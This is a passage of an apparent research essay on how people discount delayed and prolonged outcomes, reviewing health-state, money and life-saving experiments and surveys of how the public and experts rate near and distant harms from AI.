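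The problems people mind most can also change while the average score stays stable. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013), in *Time to tweak the TTO*, found that the relative importance of different domains of health, such as anxiety or depression, changed systematically with duration. If people considered pain worse than depression over ten years but depression worse than pain over twenty, no single discount factor could account for the reversal, even when there is no risk.

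### Maximal endurable time

Some people would accept a bad state for a few years but not for decades. Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982) described this pattern in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*. They asked health professionals to imagine spending a specified time in various states, and measured their preferences with a questionnaire and with certainty equivalents, which are the guaranteed outcomes that people find as good as a gamble. More participants preferred immediate death to survival as the duration grew or the state became more disabling. The researchers called the point at which attitudes to further survival changed the "maximal endurable time".

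Suppose someone values each of the first five years in severe pain at 0.4 of a healthy year, and each year after that at −0.1, and does not discount. Five years in pain are worth 2.0 healthy years, ten are worth 1.5, and thirty are worth −0.5. This person prefers five years to ten, and immediate death to thirty. Their standard gamble weight for the state is 0.40 if it lasts five years and 0.15 if it lasts ten.

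This clearly violates utility independence. V(T) rises with T because people want more healthy years, so more years in the state must always be better if W is positive and always worse if W is negative.

Estimates of how many people have such preferences vary. Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues (2007), in *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration*, asked a representative sample of 123 Dutch adults aged 18 to 45 whether living in each of five states for a given time was better than, equal to or worse than being dead. For 28% of respondents, the preference for survival declined as the duration grew, especially for the more severe states. van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues (2014), in *The Better than Dead Method*, also asked people to compare health states with being dead, and found only a small number of states with a maximal endurable time.

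To find the duration at which extra years stop being welcome, researchers have to compare shorter and longer periods in the same state, because comparisons with death do not reveal it. Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, did this with 90 economics students in Murcia. They described seven states with the EQ-5D, a standard classification covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and combined each with durations of 0, 13, 24, 38 and 57 years. In one session the students ranked the five durations for each state. In two others, a week apart, they chose between every possible pair.

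Almost half of the students (48%) had a maximal endurable time for at least one state when choosing between pairs, and 71% did when ranking. For the mildest state, which involved only moderate anxiety, 1% had one in choices and 10% in rankings. It was most common (43% and 49%) for a state in which people can walk but are in extreme pain and cannot wash, dress or do their usual activities. Extra years became unwelcome sooner in worse states, and people tended to want as little of the worst state as possible from the start, so fewer had a maximal endurable time for it (19% and 15%).

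These preferences were not very stable. Twenty students made choices that contradicted one another, for instance preferring 13 years to 24, 24 to 38, and 38 to 13. For one state, 33% of preferences switched between choosing and ranking. The students were about twenty years old and may have struggled to imagine another 57 years, but the pattern persisted, at lower rates, when Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues left that duration out. They also cite an experiment by Attema and Brouwer, which found that people discount years in states worse than death more steeply than years in states better than death. This also violates utility independence, and it is the opposite of the usual finding for money, where people discount gains faster than losses.

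### The proportional rule of thumb

Time trade-off scores for severe states often hardly change at long durations, though they should fall sharply if many people have a maximal endurable time. Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, explain this by proposing that people decide what fraction of their life they would give up and apply it to whatever duration the researcher mentions. Their answers then satisfy constant proportional trade-off even if their preferences do not.

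To test this, they looked for people who preferred the shorter of two periods in the same bad state, and compared that preference with their time trade-off answers. In the first experiment, the state was breast cancer that had spread. Of 33 women who consistently preferred living 25 years with it to living 50, 23 nevertheless said the 50 years were worth more healthy years. Further experiments with high-school students used the same cancer and migraine on four and a half or five days a week. Across all the experiments, 79 of 103 people said the option they liked less was worth more healthy years.

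The fractions also fit the explanation. Among participants in the cancer experiments who reversed in this way, 25 years were worth 13.9 healthy years on average and 50 years were worth 27.2, about 55% in both cases. When the researchers asked about the longer figures, some participants replied, "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?"

In the last experiment, the researchers showed 27 students that their answers conflicted. All of them recognised the inconsistency, but 21 did not want to change anything. The other six revised a number of healthy years, and only four of them became consistent. None gave up the preference for the shorter period with migraine. The researchers took this as a sign that choices are the better guide to what people want. Dolan and Stalmeier (2003), in *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs*, also concluded from the answers of 91 respondents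 that people seem to use a proportional rule.

This explanation weakens the evidence that duration has no effect. For example, Bleichrodt and Johannesson found that students gave almost identical time trade-off scores at ten and thirty years. The worse state scored 0.59 at both durations, and the milder one scored 0.79 and 0.78. As the table above shows, if someone discounts at 5% and gives the state a true weight of 0.8, their score should drop from 0.76 at ten years to 0.65 at thirty. Either the students barely discounted their future years or they gave up a fixed proportion of them, whatever the duration.

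The rule also creates a problem for studies that correct for discounting. Suppose someone discounts at 5% but answers every time trade-off question with 80% of the years. The correction would turn these constant answers into 0.84 at ten years and 0.92 at forty, creating an effect of duration that isn't in the answers. The 1997 paper therefore treats the raw ratio as more reliable than the corrected one. The problem may have inflated the increase in Attema and Brouwer's corrected scores in 2010, but it cannot fully explain it, because the raw scores rose too. About a third of their students had doubled their first answer when the duration went from 14 to 27 years, and the increase remained significant when these students were excluded.

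The standard gamble may also be unreliable. Stalmeier and Verheijen (2013), in *Maximal endurable time states and the standard gamble*, tested it with 59 people who judged various migraine states, and reported more preference reversals. If people ignore duration in standard gambles too, the drops that Bleichrodt and Johannesson and Matza and colleagues measured may be too small.

### Lasting harms caused by AI

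Suppose a companion chatbot leaves someone isolated for thirty years. An evaluator who measured how bad ten years of this would be and then scaled the figure up might underestimate the harm, because in the standard gamble experiments the loss usually grew somewhat faster than the value of the years affected. This risk is probably greatest for serious harms that are tolerable at first, since those were mostly the states for which people had a maximal endurable time. For a minor nuisance, such as a scheduling system that often makes mistakes, using one weight for all durations is probably a reasonable approximation.

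However, maximal endurable time has no exact counterpart for most harms from AI. In the health experiments the bad state lasts until death, so participants have to weigh more years of illness against more years of life. The isolated chatbot user will usually live about as long with or without the harm, so the alternative to a bad year is an ordinary year rather than death. The possibility that the twentieth bad year is worse than the second could still carry over, but later years could also be easier if people adapt.

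A further limitation is that most participants were only imagining being ill, and many were healthy students. Weyler and Gandjour (2011) gave 159 people in Germany a description of depression and found that those who had never had it were less likely to show a maximal endurable time than those who had. People who try to imagine decades of dependence on an AI system may similarly miss the effect of duration.

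Judging a harm to oneself also differs from judging a harm to others. In a rare comparison of the two, Lang and colleagues had participants value each state both for themselves and for a ten-year-old child. Extending the duration from ten to twenty years made no difference from either point of view. But a child's illness affects one person's health for a fairly short time, whereas when a hospital's staff lose the ability to plan treatments by hand, the loss affects many patients and could outlast everyone who works there now. The longest duration in any of these experiments was 57 years, which Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues chose to stay within their students' life expectancy.

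A standard gamble about AI would also need a worst outcome closer to the harm being valued. If the worst outcome is immediate death, most people would place the loss of a professional skill close to full health, where a difference of 0.05 can be as large as the harm itself. A researcher could, for example, ask radiation planners to compare a partial loss of skill with a gamble between no loss and a complete one, first for two years and then for twenty, and check whether the probability at which they are indifferent changes.

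## Experiments on how far off an outcome is

Delay is easier to study than duration because a researcher can offer the same prize today or next year without asking anyone to imagine decades of illness. Most experiments use sums of money and delays of no more than a few years. Because few include gambles, these experiments seldom test utility independence directly, but they can show whether any single discount function could have produced people's answers.

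### The length of the delay

In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, Richard Thaler (1981) asked people to imagine a prize they could take immediately or exchange for a larger one later, and to say how large the later prize would have to be for them to find the two equally good. For a $15 prize, the median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These answers correspond to continuously compounded annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

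A falling discount rate changes only the shape of the discount function, so it does not violate utility independence. The percentages also depend on treating utility as proportional to money. Attema (2008), in *Studies on Intertemporal Preferences with Applications to Health Economics*, points out that most early studies made this assumption or fixed the shape of the utility function in some other way, so their estimates are biased if the assumed shape is wrong.

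It is also unclear how long the discount rate keeps falling as delays grow. Frederick and colleagues plotted the average discount factor against the average delay for many studies, and the implied rate fell as the delay grew. When they left out studies with average delays of a year or less, the correlation between delay and discount factor was almost exactly zero. Experiments with money therefore give little guidance on whether to use a falling rate for effects of AI that are decades away.

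Some questions even produce discount rates that rise with delay. Shane Frederick asked 228 people about a job with both pleasant and unpleasant days. On average, 20 extra pleasant days this year were worth 21 next year or 40 in five years, which implies annual rates of 5% over one year and 15% over five.

### Small and large sums

Thaler varied the size of the prize and found that people valued $15 now as much as $60 in a year, $250 as much as $350, and $3,000 as much as $4,000. If utility is proportional to money, the one-year discount factor is 0.25 for the smallest prize and 0.75 for the largest. Most later studies that varied the amount also found that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which economists call the magnitude effect.

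This does not by itself rule out a single discount factor. Suppose that g is the discount factor for one year and that receiving nothing has a utility of zero. Then

v(15) = g · v(60) and v(3,000) = g · v(4,000)

A utility function v with the right shape can satisfy both equations, but v must also rank gambles. Someone with this v would be indifferent between $15 for certain and a probability g of winning $60, and between $3,000 for certain and the same probability g of winning $4,000.

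In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky offered participants almost exactly the larger gamble, in Israeli pounds. Four out of five preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. For someone with Thaler's median answers, that choice would put g above 0.8. The same person would then have to prefer a certain $15 to an 80% chance of $60, which seems unlikely for most people. The magnitude effect therefore probably violates utility independence, but this argument combines answers from different people. A proper test would ask the same participants about both delays and gambles.

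### Gains and losses

Thaler also asked people to imagine a traffic fine that they could pay now, or pay a larger amount for in three months, one year or three years. The implied discount rates were much lower than for prizes. Such a gap can arise because people discount gains and losses differently or because their utility function curves differently for losses. But in many later studies, a substantial share of participants preferred to take a loss immediately.

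Suppose someone would rather receive $100 today than in a year, and would also rather pay $100 today than in a year. A single discount factor cannot explain both preferences. Preferring to receive the money today implies a factor below 1, but that factor also makes a delayed loss less bad, so this person should prefer to pay later. Changing the shape of the utility function does not resolve the conflict, because the amount is the same on both dates. This is the kind of violation of utility independence that made the gamble in the earlier table change sign.

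One possible reason is dread. Loewenstein and Thaler (1989) found that discount rates depend on whether people savour or dread a future benefit or cost. Someone who would spend a year worrying about a bill may sensibly pay it now. The worry is a harm that starts immediately, and an evaluator could count it separately from the bill.

How a delay is described also affects how people value it. In an experiment by Loewenstein, people who expected to receive a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it immediately, while those who expected it immediately demanded an average of $126 to wait a year. Both groups were valuing the same one-year difference, so a function that gives both answers must include what people expected as well as the outcome and the delay.

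### The same choices in 61 countries

Much of this evidence comes from students in rich countries. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, therefore asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sooner and later payments, with amounts adapted to local currencies and standards of value. Most earlier international surveys measured the amount at which people switch from the sooner payment to the later one. Ruggeri and colleagues instead combined several choices to test for particular patterns.

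For example, someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now, shows the magnitude effect. Someone who would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, and would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year, shows the gap between gains and losses. The other tests covered present bias, the difference between delaying and speeding up a payment, and the effect of splitting an interval.

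The patterns appeared at consistent rates across the sample, so they are evidently not peculiar to Western students. People on lower incomes did not show them significantly more often, although Ruggeri and colleagues found that a country's economic inequality and broader financial circumstances were correlated with the choices its people made.

These tests are less strict than asking when someone would pay a fixed sum. If utility is proportional to money, preferring to receive $500 now rather than $550 in a year requires a discount factor below 0.91, and preferring to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year requires one above 0.91. Someone with both preferences could still be consistent if their utility function curves differently for gains and losses.

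### Money, health and the environment

*Discounting Future Green* (Hardisty and Weber, 2009) directly compared how people discount money, environmental quality and health. In three studies, participants chose between hypothetical gains or losses that would take effect immediately or after one or ten years. People discounted gains more than losses in all three domains, and whether an outcome was a gain or a loss affected their discount rates more than its domain did. Discount rates for money and the environment did not differ significantly, but people discounted health gains more steeply than other gains, and health losses less steeply than other losses.

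If health and money have separate discount functions, utility independence may still hold for gambles that involve only one of them. It fails for gambles that involve both, such as using an AI system that is equally likely to save a hospital money or harm its patients.

Measured discount rates also predict health behaviour poorly. In the studies that Attema reviews, discounting was very weakly related or unrelated to preventive behaviour, and substantially related only to addictive behaviour. But addiction may cause steep discounting rather than result from it.

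In most of this research, both options are the same good in different amounts, but real choices are often between different things, such as a basic AI system now and a different one next year. *Time Matters Less When Outcomes Differ* (Cubitt, McDonald and Read, 2018) tested whether people mind delay equally in both cases. Participants chose between items such as a box of chocolates today and a fountain pen in 60 days, then stated how much money, paid at a fixed later date, would make them accept the option they liked less.

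Suppose chocolates have a utility of 30 today and 24 in 60 days, and a pen has a utility of 25 today and 20 in 60 days. If money is measured in the same units, the required payments are:

| Preferred option | Less preferred option | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates today | Chocolates in 60 days | 6 |
| Pen today | Pen in 60 days | 5 |
| Chocolates today | Pen in 60 days | 10 |
| Pen today | Chocolates in 60 days | 1 |

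The payments add up to 11 whether the goods are the same or different. With any discount function, the two totals must be equal if each dated item has its own fixed value and the utility of money is proportional to the amount. In the experiment, however, participants were much more averse to delay when the goods were the same. One explanation Cubitt and colleagues offer is that people attend less to timing when the options also differ in other ways.

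This result conflicts with utility independence and also suggests that the value of a delayed outcome depends on what people compare it with. Experiments that vary only the date and amount of a payment may therefore exaggerate how much delay would matter in a choice between two quite different AI systems.

### Lives saved now and lives saved later

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked people in about 3,000 households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives in the future. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years.

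These answers imply a rate of 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% over a century. If the 25-year rate held for the whole century, one life today would be worth 1,296 lives in 100 years. A simple hyperbolic curve through the 25-year answer gives 21 lives. The actual answer of 45 is much closer to the hyperbolic figure, so the discount function falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, showed that such numbers depend on how the question is asked. A choice between programmes again produced steep discounting. But when he asked people, for example, to compare one death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, most considered them equally bad.

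Answers to the question about programmes may partly reflect optimism about the future, because people can suppose that medicine or technology will find another way to save the later group. The pollution question rules this out by stating that the person dies, so its answers are better evidence of how people value a future life. However, people can easily call two deaths "equally bad" because the question doesn't ask them to give anything up.

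Neither kind of question tests utility independence, because neither involves risk. The six-to-one ratio could come from an ordinary discount function that applies to every gamble over lives. The larger problem is that different questions produce different discount functions, and choosing between them is partly an ethical decision.

People sometimes discount little or not at all over very long periods. In *Decision Making, Time Horizons, and Risk in the Very Long-Term Perspective*, Svenson and Karlsson (1989) asked participants to judge leaks from stored nuclear waste in the distant future, and some gave later leaks no less weight than earlier ones. Even at an annual discount rate of 1%, a leak in a thousand years would count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a leak today. These participants may have thought the date was morally irrelevant, or may have paid it little attention.

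### How easily people overlook delay

Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, argue that people tend to give too little attention to differences in delay, and that small changes in a task can alter how much they give. To measure this, they use the discount function

f(t) = exp(−(at)^b)

Here t is the delay, a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to differences in delay. If b is 1, the function is exponential. If b is close to 0, people distinguish between now and later but hardly between one later date and another. Lowering b increases discounting for delays shorter than 1/a and reduces it for longer ones.

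The table shows the discount factors for three values of b. The value of a is 0.1 per year, chosen for illustration, so the curves cross at ten years. The two lower values of b come from Ebert and Prelec's first experiment, in which the longest delay was one year.

| Delay | b = 1 | b = 0.57 | b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50 years | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
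| 500 years | nearly 0 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

In that experiment, 309 people stated what immediate sum would be as attractive as an $80 prize delayed by between one day and one year. The estimate of b was 0.57 for people who valued the prize at all five delays, which drew their attention to the differences, and 0.35 for people who saw only one delay.

In another experiment, 100 students rated restaurant vouchers that differed in restaurant, meal size and starting date. Students who had only one minute to rate fifteen vouchers had a b of 0.27, compared with 0.60 for those with unlimited time. The starting date was the most influential feature for students with unlimited time, but under time pressure it had less influence and the restaurant had more.

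Ebert and Prelec asked 218 students to rate gift certificates. Showing some of them the delay as a row of slashes, one for every two weeks, raised b from 0.44 to 0.57. Showing the certificate's value as slashes did not significantly change how much the students valued larger amounts. In a similar experiment, an instruction to treat arrival times consistently raised b from 0.23 to 0.43, but the same instruction about money made no significant difference.

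The main analyses left out people who preferred to wait, including 23 of the 100 students in the voucher experiment, but the results were very similar with them included. These findings are consistent with utility independence, because each value of b gives an ordinary discount function, but they mean that an estimate partly reflects the layout of the questionnaire. Surveys about AI that ask each person about a single date will probably find less difference between harms in twenty years and harms in fifty than surveys that show each person both dates.

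### Splitting an interval

Daniel Read (2001) measured discounting over two years and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. People discounted more in total across the three separate periods than over the two years as a whole. Researchers call this subadditive discounting.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people apply a discount factor of 0.8 to each of three consecutive eight-month periods. Their combined discount factor over two years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. If the same people apply a factor of 0.6 when asked about the two years as a whole, splitting the interval has reduced the value they place on the outcome by about 15%.

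No discount function that depends only on the date can produce this result. If g is such a function, the discount factor between month 8 and month 16 is g(16)/g(8), and the factors for the three eight-month periods always multiply to g(24)/g(0), whether g is exponential or hyperbolic. Changing the shape of the function therefore can't account for subadditive discounting. Subadditive discounting violates the assumption that a delayed outcome has the same value however the evaluator divides up the wait, rather than utility independence specifically.

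Read's results also weaken the evidence for falling discount rates. Participants discounted at roughly the same rate over each of the three eight-month periods, so there was no sign that people became more patient about later periods. Thaler's participants may have shown lower rates over ten years than over one month partly because ten years is a longer interval.

### Judging often and judging rarely

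The assessment window can change a verdict even when the delays stay the same. Suppose an AI scheduling tool has an even chance each month of saving 200 hours of work or wasting 100, and its results in different months are independent. A manager who is averse to losses counts each hour wasted as 2.5 times as important as an hour saved. Judged over one month, the tool is worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

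so the manager rejects it. Over two months, there is a one-quarter chance of saving 400 hours, a one-half chance of saving 100 and a one-quarter chance of wasting 200:

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25

The manager now accepts the tool, because a good month can offset a bad one before the manager counts the loss. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1995) used this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation to explain why investors demand such high returns on shares.

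Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, tested the idea with repeated bets. Each bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake, so betting was profitable on average. Students who chose their stake and saw the result every round bet about half of their money. Those who chose their stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result bet about two-thirds.

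In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), Haigh and List found that the effect was stronger among traders at the Chicago Board of Trade than among students. But in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (2017), Beshears, Choi and colleagues found no such effect on total investment in shares when they made the task more realistic. The earlier results disappeared when the distribution of returns was changed, or when several days passed between people's choices and the outcomes. Myopic loss aversion is thus well established for quick sequences of simple bets, but it is doubtful how much it matters for decisions with slow feedback, including most decisions about AI.

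The manager's change of mind does not strictly violate utility independence. The same utility function ranks the monthly and the two-monthly totals, and the window only determines which results go into each total. But the values of the months are not additive, because two months worth −25 each are worth +25 when their results are combined. No discount factor can reproduce this change of sign.

People seem to judge risks at different dates separately unless someone combines the risks for them. In *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams*, Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017) asked 144 students to choose between options such as $10 for certain and an even chance of $20, both in a week. They then added the same independent chance of a later payment to both options. If the students had combined the dates before weighing the probabilities, about 70% of them should have changed their choices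 in predictable directions. Choices changed in about half of all cases, but the direction matched the prediction no better than chance. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people judge independent risks at different dates largely separately, with a good deal of noise.

People find it harder to value large, certain losses separately from other outcomes. *New paradoxes in intertemporal choice* (Rao, 2011) reports a hypothetical choice given to 90 students between ¥1 million now and ¥5 million in ten years, in which 77% took the money now. When both options also included a loss of ¥2 million in one year, 71% chose to wait for the ¥5 million. If people add up separate discounted values, the shared loss should make no difference. The reversal therefore violates additivity across dates rather than utility independence. A similar reversal occurred with apples, so the effect does not depend on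 large debts. An evaluator who values an AI system's early benefits and later harms separately may therefore reach a different verdict from one who considers the whole sequence.

### Doubt about delivery

A common objection to these experiments is that people prefer earlier payments because they doubt the later ones will arrive. Thaler's participants valued $20 in a month at $15. Someone with no time preference would give the same answer if their utility were proportional to money and they thought there was a 25% chance the later payment would never come.

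Doubt about being paid can also explain a falling discount rate. If most of the risk arises as soon as the participant leaves without the money, the first month of delay will lower the value of the prize far more than any later month. Certainty may also have a special appeal. Andreoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Andreoni and Sprenger had people divide money between a sooner and a later payment. People divided the money substantially differently when both payments were certain than when each had a 50% chance of arriving. Standard theory predicts no difference, because the two payments are equally likely in both cases. If only immediate payments feel certain, the appeal of certainty could produce steep discounting over short delays.

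Choices about money are also hard to interpret, because people do not usually spend a payment the moment they receive it. Someone who takes $100 today may need to pay a bill, expect prices to rise, or plan to save it. These reasons for wanting money early do not show that the person cares less about their later welfare. They also do not apply to a harm such as losing a professional skill, because nobody can save a skill or borrow against it.

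But doubt cannot explain several other findings. If a future loss might never happen, people should want to postpone it, yet many choose to take it at once. Showing a delay as slashes does not make a gift certificate less likely to arrive. Splitting two years into three periods does not change the risk over the whole two years, so doubt alone should not produce subadditive discounting. Doubt could explain the magnitude effect only if people thought small prizes were less likely to arrive than large ones.

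Doubt about the outcome is often reasonable for lives and for the effects of AI, but respondents may already have included it in their answers. Suppose a harm in thirty years has a 50% chance of happening, and a respondent rates it half as bad as the same harm today for that reason alone. If an analyst treats the rating as a discount factor of 0.5 and then multiplies by the 50% probability, the harm counts for only a quarter as much as the same harm today. To avoid this double counting, researchers have to tell respondents to assume that the harm will certainly happen, or ask them separately how likely they think it is.

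## Surveys of how people rate near and distant effects of AI

Researchers who study discounting with payments or imagined illness can keep the outcome the same and change only its timing. Surveys about AI cover more relevant outcomes, from lost jobs to human extinction, but the distant outcomes usually differ from the near ones in much more than timing.

### Existential and immediate risks

Some critics argue that warnings about an AI catastrophe distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. Separate groups first read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

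In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated each kind of outcome on whether AI could cause it, how likely it was within the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They rated existential risks lower than immediate ones on the first two questions, but about the same on impact. The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

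The lower ratings are not evidence of discounting. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in thirty years should call it unlikely, however much they care about it. The impact question asked people to suppose that the outcome had already occurred, so there was no delay to discount.

The impact ratings are also hard to interpret as values. If they were utilities, people would be nearly indifferent between AI causing an existential catastrophe and AI spreading bias. Participants may have judged each outcome against others of its kind, or the scale's maximum of 10 may have kept them from rating a catastrophe much higher.

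In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared near and distant harms more directly. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the US to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

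Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that diffuse or long-term threats do not move people who see no immediate personal stake in them.

Distance alone cannot explain this ranking, because participants also tended to pick messages about inequality and mental health as the least persuasive, and people can already see those problems around them. One message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's overall result. Participants chose the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst.

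The test also measured how well a message motivates people, which is different from how bad they think the harm is. Someone may consider extinction the worst outcome and still not sign a petition, perhaps because they doubt it would help. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In a survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People were about equally concerned about the two when they did not have to choose between them.

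### Expecting a development within a decade

People might also care less about an AI development if they do not expect it soon. In an early test of this, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany for *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do, from driving cars to deciding about people's deaths. For each one, they said whether they expected it in the next decade, how risky and useful it would be, and how positive they felt about it overall.

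Across the 71 topics, expectation had a correlation of 0.15 with risk, 0.28 with benefit and 0.05 with the overall rating, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Risk and benefit together explained 96% of the differences in the overall rating. Brauner and colleagues concluded that how distant a development feels apparently does not affect how people evaluate it.

The data do not support such a strong conclusion. With only 71 topics, the true correlation with benefit could easily be as high as 0.4. The scale also ran from "will not happen" to "will happen", so a low score could mean "in thirty years" or "never". Participants gave some of their lowest scores to the ideas that AI would be a family member and would have a sense of responsibility, and many probably considered these impossible rather than distant.

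A later survey put the same 71 scenarios to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* that the experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. AI experts also differ from the public in their knowledge of AI and their reasons for working on it, so this result does not show that expecting something sooner makes people like it more.

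### A five-year window and five levels of harm

In the most detailed recent survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. They chose five years because experts could still use current trends, but AI capabilities could change sharply in that time. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Its three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

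For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within the five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

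| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks still had a chance above 10%, and all 24 had a chance of at least 5%.

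These percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

The average severity scores also aren't utilities, and they can't be used to rank gambles because they treat every step on the scale as equally large. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have an average severity of 3. But for physical harm, "substantial" means between 1 and 99 casualties, so the first risk causes at most 99, while the second causes more than 500,000 deaths on average.

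The five-year window leaves out any harm that begins in 2031. It is less clear whether experts counted all of a harm that begins in 2029 and lasts for decades, or only the part before September 2030.

The five-year window may have affected how experts rated slow harms. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked twentieth for severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most over the same five years. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have had concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. Gradual loss of skill could be one of them, because it may cause few deaths or large financial losses before 2030.

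### Extinction with and without a time limit

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that comes close to isolating the effect of the assessment window. Respondents who answered about extinction saw one of three similar questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another was identical except that it added "within the next 100 years".

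*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 16.2% and a median of 5% when there was no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an average of 14.4% with the 100-year limit. This small difference of 1.8 percentage points could be due to chance, because individual answers range from almost zero to near certainty.

If the gap is real, researchers place almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. But those whose question gave no time limit may have assumed a limit of about a century, or may not have thought about the period at all. This is plausible because each researcher saw only one version of the question, and Ebert and Prelec found that people are less sensitive to delay when they see only one date.

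Forecasts over much shorter periods differ more. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The 2030 questions used a less extreme outcome, such as 800 million deaths, which should have made the figure higher, so the shorter period probably explains why it is much lower. However, the two estimates may come from different groups of forecasters.

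The choice of respondents can affect the results far more than the time limit does. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of the question that had no time limit. Their average was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. However, the audience was self-selected, the question specified "unimpeded" AI development, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

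Individual researchers differ just as widely. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The highest estimate has the shortest stated period, so the time limit does not explain these differences.

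### Why these answers do not isolate the horizon

None of these probabilities measures how bad people think extinction would be, or how much less they would mind if it came later. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% could disagree completely about how much faster the economy would have to grow to justify taking it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates the probability of extinction from the highest probability that a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for growth.

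Ratings of concern combine how likely people think a harm is with how much they discount the future. Suppose two people rate their concern about an AI catastrophe in forty years, on a scale where 100 is the same catastrophe happening today for certain. Both give a rating of 20, one because they put its probability at 20% and do not discount, and the other because they put it at 65% but discount at 3% a year, which multiplies its value by 0.31. Researchers who record only these ratings cannot tell whether a person doubts the forecast or cares less about the future.

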